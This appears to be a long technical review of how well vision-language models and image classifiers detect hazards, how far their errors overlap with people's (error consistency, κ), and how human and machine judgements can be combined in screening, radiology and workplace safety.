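Vision-language models now make far fewer basic mistakes about what is in a picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. Each model described every image in a sentence, and the researchers measured how close each description was in meaning to the best of 20 human descriptions.

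The four older models often missed important objects, misidentified them or mentioned things that were not there. Sometimes they recognised an object but left it out of the description. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors, and their descriptions were about as good as the top human ones. They did equally well on 100 similar photographs that had never been online, so they had not simply memorised the film stills.

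Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of each image at a time to find which parts mattered most to the description. The newer models still sometimes depended on different parts than people did. Of all the error types, this one reduced similarity to the best human description the least. Descriptions with no identified error had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.56 where the model depended on different regions and 0.38 where it invented an object. In safety scenes, the regions that GPT-4o picks out broadly match where people look, according to *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention* (2026).

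The task was to summarise a scene, and the newer models were instructed to leave out objects that did not help to explain it. A good summary of a building site might not mention a missing guardrail. An inspector also has to know which rules apply, so a model could identify everything in the scene correctly and still make the wrong judgement.

Vo and colleagues tried to distinguish errors in recognizing a photograph's subject from gaps in a model's knowledge. They first checked whether the model could confirm the name of the subject, such as an animal or landmark, and reject three wrong names. If it could, but then answered a factual question about the subject incorrectly, they repeated the question with the name included. A correct answer this time meant that the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggested that it lacked the fact.

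Missing knowledge was usually the largest cause of error. It accounted for wrong answers to about 37% of all questions about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 51–64% of those about plants and animals. Failure to recognise the subject accounted for wrong answers to 9–23% of questions in the first group and 6–26% in the second. The models got 13–21% of questions wrong, depending on the model and the type of subject, only because they did not retrieve a fact they had. The four models were fairly small, and the questions were harder than most people would ask.

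For hazards, missing knowledge may be less of an obstacle. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on computer-generated pictures of laboratories. The models performed best when given a written description of the objects and their arrangement, and worst when given only the picture. Prompting them to work out the arrangement before looking for hazards improved their results with pictures alone. They evidently had a good deal of knowledge about laboratory safety but did not always apply it to the pictures.

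Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, examined this problem more closely with 355 pairs of images made from photographs of excavators. In each pair, Zhou pasted the same worker into the same scene, once near the excavator and once well away from it. Zhou then asked two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the machine might strike the worker. Qwen falsely flagged 74% of the scenes with a distant worker. InternVL flagged every image, whether the worker was near or far.

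Both models had nevertheless registered the distance. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity could tell near from far in scenes it had not seen before, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. Their hazard scores were also higher for the near image in 79% and 73% of pairs. Zhou describes the average score as:

S = b + Δr

Here r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far away, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and b is the score when the worker is far away. The model answers "hazard" if S is above zero, so a large positive b causes a false alarm even if the model measures distance well. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen flagged only 11% of the scenes. In Qwen, adding a worker anywhere in the picture raised the score 2.4 times as much as moving the worker close to the machine did, and in InternVL 3.2 times as much. The models seem to have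 learned that workers and excavators together mean danger, a shortcut much like the chest drain.

Better image recognition alone would not fix this. Zhou cut Qwen's false alarm rate from 64% to 42%, at the same hit rate, by making the model's decision depend on its internal signal for distance. Changing the threshold produced a smaller improvement. A false alarm rate of 42% is still too high for routine monitoring, because a site where workers often pass excavators at a safe distance would get constant alarms.

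### Tests on worksites and roads

Recent tests give very different impressions of how well models judge hazards. *SafeSceneReason* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on 1,000 of its multiple-choice questions about hazards, their causes and how to prevent them. The questions were based on workplace images and official accident reports. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, with hazards such as weaving motorcycles and buses that block the view. The table compares the best general-purpose model's score in each test with the score possible without looking at the images, either by guessing or by always giving the most common answer.

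| Test | Task | Score without looking | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Answer questions about workplace safety | 25% | 88.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | Choose the hazard from four similar options | 25% | 55.8% |
| Al Maruf and colleagues | Decide whether a road scene contains a hazard | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Al Maruf and colleagues | Decide whether the danger is immediate or may develop later | 80.8% | 12.4% |

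GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.7% overall and 89.3% on the 84 questions about identifying hazards. Claude Fable 5 scored 74.1% overall. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 37.4% to 89.0% after training on thousands of similar questions with worked reasoning. Training on safety material clearly helps, although part of the gain may come from learning how the questions are written.

The lower scores that Cui and colleagues reported partly reflect older models and deliberately confusing answer options. Some of their labels are also debatable, but when they rechecked 60 difficult questions that Gemini 3 Flash had answered wrongly, they kept the original label for 78%, so most of those errors were real.

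The road results are much worse. In 404 of the 500 scenes, the danger was one that might develop later, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a bus, and the models rarely classified it that way. InternVL3-8B rated severity most accurately of the three, at 61.2%, yet it identified none of the 58 scenes that the researchers had rated as highly severe. The severity ratings are partly subjective, since one student labelled each image and two others reviewed it, but missing all 58 is still a serious failure that isn't visible in the overall accuracy figure.

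Large and small models may also fail in different ways. Cui and colleagues asked models to describe the hazard in each of 1,114 photographs or confirm that there was none. Kimi K2.5 failed badly on 304. In 52% of these failures, it described a plausible hazard that did not match the experts' label, and another 31% were false alarms in safe scenes. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B failed on 495, and 71% of those were missed hazards. A company that chooses a small model because it can run cheaply on site may therefore miss more hazards, while a larger model may lead to more unnecessary inspections.

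Neither Zhu's team nor Cui's gave safety professionals the same questions as the models, so we cannot tell from their scores whether the models match human experts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Replace an EHS Professional?* (Bodiagina, 2026) describes a small comparison by the safety magazine ISHN, which posted 11 workplace photographs on LinkedIn during 2025 and gave the same pictures to a GPT-based model. The model often listed more items than the professionals did, but many were duplicates. It also described sealed paint cans as open and missed a face shield that a worker was wearing. The professionals were better at working out what people had been doing. For example, they inferred from a boot on a radiator that workers were drying their footwear there, which is a fire risk. The comparison used few photographs and only one model, and it did not count hits and false alarms, so it only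 illustrates the kinds of mistake to look for.

Models have improved quickly, so older scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In *iSafetyBench* (2025), most of the eight models tested on industrial videos scored between 35% and 50%. The top four reached 55–65% on fires and explosions but stayed below 30% on subtler incidents, such as those involving lifting by hand. The best 2026 models can answer most multiple-choice questions about workplace safety, but such tests don't measure what share of hazards the models would catch on a live camera feed, where hazards are rare and there are no answer choices.

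### Repeated flaws

People apply a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard when hazards are rare, but a fixed classifier keeps the threshold its operator set. It also does not tire, and it normally produces the same score each time it processes the same image with the same settings.

Because of this consistency, a second copy of the same software is useless as a second opinion. If one copy misses a knife because of its angle, every copy will miss it in the same image, whereas a second look by a person can catch some of the hazards that people miss at random. Finding out whether people and machines miss the same images requires testing them on the same set.

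Consistent errors also matter when someone is trying to get past a checkpoint. In the four-year airport study, screeners missed 21% of the items in covert tests. If those misses were random, someone would have only about a 1% chance of getting through three times in a row. Human misses are not entirely random, so the true figure is probably higher. But a way of packing a weapon that reliably gets it past a classifier could work at every airport with the same software and similar scanners.

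This kind of flaw is easier to correct than a human habit once someone finds it. The supplier can add suitable training images, retrain the classifier and send the new version to every site. But an update can also introduce a new flaw at every site on the same day, so operators need to repeat their tests after every update.

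## Measuring whether people and machines fail on the same images

Two observers with the same hit rate may miss the same hazards or completely different ones. Suppose a screener and a classifier each examine the same 1,000 images of bags that contain a weapon, and each misses 100. If they miss the same 100, using both catches no more bags than using either alone. If their misses don't overlap, together they catch every bag. Both have a hit rate of 90% in either case, so researchers can't measure the overlap from hit rates alone. They have to give both observers the same images and compare their answers one image at a time.

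### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic for how far two raters agree, to compare human and machine errors. Their measure, called error consistency, counts two observers as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong.

Some agreement is inevitable. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, independent errors would produce this much agreement:

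expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Independent errors give a κ of 0, and a negative κ means the observers agree less often than they would if their errors were independent.

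Take a person who misses 20% of hazards and a machine that misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. If their errors have a correlation of r, the share is larger. With a and b for the two miss rates:

share missed by both = ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, the person and the machine both miss 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 6.8%, of the hazards. Both find 76.8%, so they agree on 83.6%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. Error consistency is therefore (0.836 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.37.

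| Overlap between the errors | Hazards missed by both | κ | Share of the machine's misses that the person finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.15 | 100% |
| Independent errors | 2% | 0 | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 6.8% | 0.37 | 32% |
| Greatest possible | 10% | 0.62 | 0% |

In the last row, the person misses everything that the machine misses, yet κ is only 0.62. It can't go higher because the person also misses another 10% of hazards that the machine finds. Unequal accuracies always cap κ in this way. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one observer is perfect, κ is 0 however accurate the other is.

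A low κ is therefore weak evidence that two observers complement each other. Suppose the machine improves until it misses only 2% of hazards, and the person still misses every hazard the machine misses. The person then adds nothing to the hit rate, yet κ is only 0.15. Raw κ values are also not comparable between pairs of observers with different accuracies. For safety work, the last column of the table is often more useful than κ.

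κ is easier to interpret when two observers are equally accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that in this case, if one observer copied some of the other's answers and gave the rest independently, κ would equal the share of copied answers needed to produce the observed agreement.

Anyone using κ for hazard detection should also calculate it separately for hazardous and harmless images. At a base rate of 4.2%, the explosives detector described earlier makes 105 misses and 862 false alarms per 10,000 images. A single κ for all images would therefore mostly reflect whether people raise the same false alarms as the detector.

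### From early networks to vision-language models

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 neural networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. The main test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and the correct answer was the category of the object that supplied the shape.

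On these pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also averaged 0.07 with people, and its errors closely matched those of ResNet-50 (0.71). The networks generally agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs differed considerably. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably recognised objects in different ways, and warned that combining several networks might help less than engineers hoped.

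Part of the gap came from the choice of test. Networks of that kind relied heavily on texture and people rely on shape, so images that set texture against shape were bound to separate them. On plain black silhouettes, the more accurate networks did make more human-like errors. Differences in accuracy also lowered κ, as people named 75% of the silhouettes correctly and the networks 54%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, a 2025 paper, criticizes the human–machine results for this effect of accuracy on κ. It also compared networks with monkeys and found that two networks agreed about as much (0.23) as two monkeys did (0.22).

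*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image more flexibly, had a somewhat higher κ with people than ResNet did. However, κ depends only on whether an answer is wrong, not on what the wrong answer was. When Tuli and colleagues compared which objects people and models mistook for which others, ResNet's errors were more human-like. The wrong answer can matter a great deal in hazard detection, because a classifier that labels a gun as a knife still raises an alarm, but one that labels it as a hairdryer doesn't.

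Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report κ for much larger models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.43. Between models and people, κ was 0.26 for ViT-22B, a very large transformer; 0.28 for a version of OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned web images; and 0.31 for the image generator Imagen.

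Wolff and colleagues attribute Imagen's more human-like errors to the way it shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. This is a simpler explanation than other researchers' suggestion that the errors came from learning to generate images. When Wolff's team blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its κ rose to 0.37. The best amount of blur roughly matched the detail that human eyes lose when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. Blurring also cut OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a model much more accurate than people can't keep making the same mistakes they do.

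Small differences between models deserve little weight. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models and found that people agreed with one another more than with the models, but the uncertainty around each score was too wide to separate neighbouring models in the ranking. *LAION-C* (2025), which used new kinds of distorted image, likewise reported model–human values from 0.15 to 0.45.

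On at least one task, a few recent models' errors match people's about as closely as people's errors match each other's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had tried to identify. The average κ between two people was 0.49. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and 30 of those had a κ with people below 0.49. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached or exceeded 0.49, with the highest values between 0.54 and 0.59. Those values are within the human range, since the most typical of the ten people scored 0.62 against the other nine. With only 80 silhouettes, the order of the leading models is uncertain.

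Models resemble people less when answering questions about photographs and other images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 960 such questions to 20 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and to people under four viewing conditions. When people read the question first and had unlimited time, one person's κ with the majority of the others averaged 0.63. The best match between any model and people was about 0.4.

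| Test | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shape against texture (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.07 for ResNet-50 |
| 17 sets of altered pictures (Wolff and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.26–0.31, or 0.37 with blurring |
| Silhouettes (Athreya and Malladi) | 0.49 | 0.54–0.59 for the strongest models |
| Questions about images (Kang and colleagues) | 0.63 | about 0.4 at best |

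The gap has therefore narrowed, but it has closed only for a few models on one task. It may never close on κ, because the best models are becoming more accurate than people, which limits how high κ can go. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for people. Even if a person of average accuracy had missed every question that Gemini missed, the κ between them would be only 0.46.

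Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the stronger models, about three-quarters of these came from three sets that included questions about small details in large images. The people could not zoom in, so some of those details may have been too small for them to see. Only two of the 518 questions that people answered correctly were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. Strong models evidently do not all fail on the same questions that people find easy, so a second, different model may now be more useful than the 2020 results suggested.

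### How a less accurate person can help

A person can improve on a machine's results even when the machine is more accurate. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They compared 13 methods of training networks on 40,000 pictures labelled by ordinary online workers, who had made many mistakes. On 10,000 other pictures, individual workers were right about 82% of the time and the networks between 84.5% and 90.0%.

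The networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different workers' labels or used different network designs. People's mistakes were more varied and often differed from the networks'.

Liu and colleagues measured the most that a pair could achieve by counting a picture as correct if either member had labelled it correctly. A network trained by the standard method was right on 85.0% of the pictures and one worker on 81.9%, but at least one of them was right on 95.8%. Both were therefore wrong on 4.2%, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a κ of about 0.11. Pairing the same network with the most accurate of the other networks gave only 92.3%, with a κ of about 0.56. That second network was more accurate overall than the worker, but it was right on only 49% of the pictures that the first network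 got wrong, compared with 72% for the worker.

In practice, no one can know in advance whether the person or the network is right, but the networks' confidence scores gave a good indication. People did better than the networks on pictures where the networks had low confidence or disagreed with each other. A network's accuracy rose in step with its confidence, while human accuracy on the same pictures rose only about a tenth as fast. But when people found a picture difficult, taking a long time over it or disagreeing about it, the networks also did worse.

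Liu and colleagues then replaced the network's answer with a worker's whenever the network's confidence was 0.6 or lower. This raised the standard network's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, to about 90%, and the best network's from 90.0% to 92.7%. Both are cases of complementarity, since each pair did better than either member alone. Using another network's answers instead of the worker's added only 2.4 and 1.2 points, respectively.

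Adding more people improved accuracy further. The majority vote of three workers was right 91.0% of the time without any machine, more often than any of the networks. Combining that vote with the standard network raised the network's accuracy to about 93%. An organisation whose machine is more accurate than any one employee should therefore also compare it with a small group of employees, if it can afford the extra labour.

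Other systems may not gain as much. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing results on the test pictures, so the gain could be smaller on new pictures. They also trained the networks on deliberately flawed labels. With correct labels, the best networks make very few mistakes on this collection, so a person who is right 82% of the time would have much less to correct.

### Different overlap for misses and false alarms

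People may be good at correcting one kind of machine error and poor at correcting another. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) compares errors in judging whether two photographs show the same person. It tests two face recognition models, both trained on the same collection of about ten million photographs, on the faces of 600 people, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of people labelled Asian, Black and White.

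Together the models were right on 93.5% of the pairs. The researchers showed online participants all 363 pairs the models got wrong and 180 of those they got right. Three people judged each pair, and their average answer counted as the human judgement.

People wrongly matched only 4.8% of the 126 pairs of different faces that the models had wrongly matched. But they rejected about 30% of the pairs that did show the same person, and they tended to reject the ones the models had also gotten wrong. Pairs that both models got wrong were generally harder for people than pairs that only one got wrong.

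If the software is searching for a wanted person, a false match is a false alarm and a rejected true match is a miss. A human reviewer would be very good at removing false alarms but less good at recovering misses. A single κ computed over all the pairs would hide this difference.

As in Liu's experiment, the models' scores could be used to identify where human help was useful. When people reviewed the least certain 10% of pairs first, accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Most of the errors they corrected were false matches. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues recommend also prioritizing pairs on which the two models disagree, because people are more likely to get those right.

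Human error rates also depend on who does the reviewing. White participants misjudged 10% of the pairs of White faces and 45% of the pairs of Black faces, while Black participants misjudged 4% of the pairs of Black faces and 55% of the pairs of White faces. The models' error rates were between 7% and 9% for every group. The participants were not trained examiners, but the differences are large enough that an average human error rate could badly misrepresent a particular reviewer.

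The participants judged the faces without knowing the models' decisions, and people who know a model's decision may correct fewer errors. In January 2020, American police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software falsely matched his face, the country's first documented wrongful arrest of this kind.

### From everyday objects to hazards

Most of these tests asked people to name one large object in a picture, whereas a screener has to search a crowded image for something that is usually absent. A machine doesn't make the errors that come from an incomplete search, so its misses could overlap less with a screener's than these tests suggest. But both may miss a blade lying edge-on, because so little of its shape is visible.

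The short viewing times also limit what we can conclude from the results. A fifth of a second is too short for people to look around a picture, whereas a radiologist may spend a minute or more on a scan. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people were right 67% of the time after an 80-millisecond glimpse and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked at their own pace. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition, but only six did in the second. Older models that process the image separately from the question made errors most like those of people who had only glimpsed the image, while most of the newer ones made errors more like those of people who had taken their time.

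Giving people more time creates another difficulty, because they make fewer errors and a larger share of the remaining errors are random. Wolff and colleagues avoided longer viewing times partly for this reason. Random errors are useful when combining people and machines, though, because a machine has no particular tendency to miss the same images.

How common hazards are in the test also matters. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in the laboratory. Other readers found many of the cancers missed in the clinic, so a machine might have found them too. A laboratory test with frequent hazards would leave out most of these extra misses, so it could underestimate how much the machine would help.

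Human labels cause a different problem. If the experts who label a test image all overlook a hazard, the image counts as harmless. A machine that flags the hazard is then scored as giving a false alarm, while people and machines that miss it are scored as correct. In medicine, a biopsy can show whether disease is present, but doctors normally order one only after someone suspects it. The hazards that people and machines both miss are therefore the most likely to be absent from the data. Planting known hazards, as airports do in covert tests, avoids this problem.

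There are also rarely enough hazard images to tell whether errors are correlated. Suppose a hospital tests the person and machine from the earlier example on 100 images with hazards. On average, they would both miss two of the same images if their errors were independent, and about seven if the correlation were 0.4. But the chance of exactly four shared misses is about 9% with independent errors and 10% with correlated ones, so that result would hardly help the hospital decide between the two.

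Klein and colleagues estimate that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 images, and ideally a test on which observers are right about 75% of the time. Above 90% accuracy, observers make too few errors for a stable result. That 75% target is a problem for hazard detection, where an observer who misses a quarter of the hazards may not be fit for the job.

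Asking a model to predict human mistakes does not replace testing people. Kang and colleagues instructed 12 models to answer as a person would under a particular viewing condition, such as a brief glimpse. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but the new answers were no closer to people's actual answers.

Airports may already have much of the data they need to compare screeners' misses with a classifier's. The four-year study of threat image projection recorded almost 1.2 million decisions by screeners on images with a known threat. If an airport keeps such images, it can run a classifier on them and count how many threats both the screeners and the classifier missed. It would have to check that the classifier was detecting the weapons and not flaws in the projected images. It would need a separate test for false alarms.

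### If machines make more human-like mistakes

A human check would be less valuable if the machine's errors were more like a person's, unless the machine also made fewer errors. With the miss rates of 20% and 10% used earlier, each increase of 0.1 in κ adds 1.3 percentage points to the share of hazards that both miss. At ResNet-50's κ of 0.07, both would miss 2.9% of hazards, and the person would find 71% of those the machine missed. At 0.49, the average κ between two people classifying silhouettes, both would miss 8.4%, and the person would find 16% of those the machine missed. These κ values come from tests on everyday objects, so they illustrate the effect but don't predict its size for real hazards.

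Agreement would also be weaker evidence that a bag is safe. If a screener and a classifier both pass a bag, it is about 3.4 times as likely to contain a weapon when their errors have a correlation of 0.4 as when their errors are independent. Someone trying to disguise a weapon on camera could exploit correlated errors by checking whether the disguise fools other people. The more human-like the classifier's errors, the more likely the same disguise would fool it too.

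A better hit rate can outweigh the greater overlap in errors. A machine that missed only 2% of hazards would leave no more than 2% undetected, even if the person missed all of them too, which is as good as the original pair with fully independent errors. There would then need to be another reason to keep the person, such as removing false alarms or noticing when the machine has broken down.

Human-like errors could make a classifier easier to supervise, because people may find them easier to anticipate. An operator can guess that a classifier will struggle with a half-hidden knife, but not that it will miss a clearly visible one because the image came from a particular make of scanner. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ask whether human-like errors make it easier or harder for people to judge a model's accuracy, but their experiment did not test this.

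Liu and colleagues propose using human-like errors in a fully automated system. A classifier that made mistakes like a person's might be less accurate by itself but could work well in combination with a conventional one, much as the online workers did. One easy way to try this, based on the blurring experiment, is to run the same model on a sharp and a blurred copy of each image. The two runs would probably still share many errors, so a developer would need to measure how many of the hazards missed in the sharp copies are detected in the blurred ones.

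## Combining two separate judgements by a fixed rule

When a person and a machine judge every image separately, neither can influence the other, but a rule is needed to turn their two answers into one decision. If the answers are only yes or no, the rule can flag an image when either observer flags it, or only when both do. If the observers also report how strong their evidence is, the rule can weigh one's evidence against the other's, which usually catches more hazards for the same number of false alarms.

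### Flagging if either does, or only if both do

The person in the previous section misses 20% of hazards, and the machine misses 10%. In this example, the person also flags 5% of harmless images, the machine flags 9%, and their errors are independent.

Under the either rule, the pair misses a hazard only if both observers miss it, which happens for 2% of hazards. The pair clears a harmless image only if both observers clear it, which happens for 0.95 × 0.91, or 86.4%, of harmless images, so the false alarm rate is 13.6%. Under the both rule, the pair catches 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%, of hazards and misses 28%. Its false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.09, or 0.45%.

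The table shows the results for 10,000 images at a base rate of 4.2%.

| Who decides | Hazards missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84 | 479 | 41% | 94.4% |
| Machine alone | 42 | 862 | 30% | 91.0% |
| Either flags | 8 | 1,298 | 24% | 86.9% |
| Both flag | 118 | 43 | 88% | 98.4% |

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the either rule "diagnostic alertness" and the both rule "diagnostic skepticism". They note that skepticism can be more accurate when the condition is rare, and alertness when it is common. They also prove that a rule that accepts the two observers' answer when they agree is more accurate than both the person and the machine only if it usually settles disagreements correctly, both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the machine.

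In the example, an image that only one observer flags contains a hazard 8% of the time. Siding with the alarm is therefore usually wrong, and the both rule is more accurate than the person or the machine alone, even though it misses more hazards than either. If errors are weighted by how bad they are, the both rule is best only when a miss is less than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The machine alone is best from there up to about 13 times, and the either rule is best above that. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the either rule becomes worthwhile only when a miss is about 5,700 times as bad as a false alarm.

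Correlated errors make the "either" and "both" rules less useful. If the correlation is 0.4, the person and the machine miss the same 6.8% of hazards, so adding the person to the machine catches another 3.2% of hazards, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. If their false alarms have the same correlation, the "either" rule's false alarm rate falls to 11.1%, but the "both" rule's rises from 0.45% to 2.9%.

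The operator could also catch more hazards by lowering the machine's threshold, without paying anyone to look at the images. If the machine's evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, it would have to flag 28% of harmless images to reach a hit rate of 98%. The either rule reaches that hit rate with only 13.6% when the person's and machine's errors are independent, so the person is clearly useful. If both misses and false alarms are correlated, the advantage is smaller. The pair then catches 93.2% of hazards at a false alarm rate of 11.1%, compared with 12.9% for the machine alone at the same hit rate. If only the misses are correlated, the pair's false alarm rate stays at 13.6%, so lowering the machine's threshold is the better choice.

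### The either rule in hospitals

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three programs on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding inside the skull. The on-call radiologists, mostly trainees, missed 24 of the bleeds, and the best program, Aidoc, missed 17. If their errors had been independent, about two bleeds would have been missed by both. Seven were, which implies an error correlation of about 0.26. Even so, the either rule raised the radiologists' hit rate from 86% to 96%.

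Adding a program helps less when it misses the same bleeds as the radiologists. One of the other programs found 64% of all the bleeds but only three of the 24 that the radiologists had missed, so adding it would have raised their hit rate to just 88%. A hospital that knew only the program's overall hit rate would have expected it to find about 15 of the 24.

Järlevi and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would recognise and dismiss every false alarm from the software, which kept the total at the radiologists' own 21. Without that assumption, the either rule with Aidoc would have produced between 39 and 60 false alarms, depending on how many the radiologists and Aidoc had in common. The hit rates may also be too high, because the researchers treated a scan as clear if neither of its two radiologists nor any of the programs had flagged it. The figures therefore omit any bleed that all of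 them missed.

Breast screening allows a larger test because many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and the AI software Transpara separately examined mammograms from 15,356 women in Germany. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a conference of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The table gives the results for different combinations of readers.

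| Readers | Share of the 115 known cancers flagged | Cases sent to the conference | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 76.5% | 887 | 494 |
| Software | 88.7% | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 91.3% | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and the software | 96.5% | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 100% | 2,264 | 838 |

The hit rates leave out cancers that all three readers missed, because nobody knows how many there were. This makes the last hit rate 100% by definition and the others too high.

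Under the either rule, replacing the second radiologist with the software would have caught about six more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. It would also have sent 32% more cases to the conference but led to only 2% more recalls, because the conference dismissed most of the extra alarms. The extra alarms therefore mainly took up the radiologists' time and had much less effect on healthy women. The judgements were separate only in the first stage, because those at the conference could see the software's findings.

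Counting cancers also ignores differences in how dangerous they are. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a type that usually grows slowly. The software missed four of the 12 triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues conclude that screening programmes should keep human readers.

In a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus software found 261 cancers among 58,344 cases and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such studies. The difference was again small, but it suggests that software can replace the second radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found.

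The less two observers' errors overlap, the more often they disagree, and someone has to resolve those disagreements. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one radiologist with software on 275,900 past mammograms. The share of cases that needed a further opinion rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the human workload still fell by 30–45% because the software did half of the initial readings.

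For some hazards, humans and AI may miss very few of the same cases. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* covers hip fractures that are hard to see because the bone has not shifted. The either rule, which flags an X-ray if the radiologist or the AI reports a fracture, missed only two of 197 fractures. Half of the X-rays in that test showed a fracture, so radiologists may have been readier to report one than they would be in an emergency department.

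### Weighing graded evidence

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the observer was almost certain or nearly undecided. A rule that uses the strength of each observer's evidence can flag an image that both observers found slightly suspicious, and clear an image that only one did.

Signal detection theory gives the best possible result. Let d_H and d_M be the discriminability of the person and the machine, and let ρ be the correlation between their evidence among images of the same kind, whether hazardous or harmless. If the evidence follows equally wide bell curves, and ρ is the same for hazardous and harmless images, the best combined discriminability is:

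d′² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

The rule that achieves it adds up the two observers' evidence, measured in standard deviations, with these weights:

weight on the person = d_H − ρ·d_M

weight on the machine = d_M − ρ·d_H

Suppose the person has a d′ of 1.5 and the machine 2.0. At a false alarm rate of 9%, the person alone would miss 44% of hazards and the machine alone 25%. The table shows what the pair could achieve.

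| Correlation of the evidence (ρ) | Combined d′ | Misses at a false alarm rate of 9% | Person's weight relative to the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 12% | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.29 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 2.14 | 21% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.03 | 24% | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 25% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.12 | 22% | −0.46 |

The person adds nothing at a correlation of 0.75, which is the ratio of the two d′ values. At that point, the person's evidence is equivalent to the machine's evidence with extra noise. Above 0.75 the pair improves again, but only because the person's weight becomes negative. The rule then uses the person's evidence to estimate the errors the two share and subtracts that estimate from the machine's score. This would be hard to rely on in practice, because a small mistake in the estimated correlation could make the combined result worse than the machine's alone. It would also be hard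 to explain to a screener why a stronger suspicion makes an alarm less likely.

The choice of weights matters less when the correlation is low. With independent evidence, weighting both observers equally gives a d′ of 2.47, close to the best possible 2.50. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.53, equal weighting does worse than using the machine alone.

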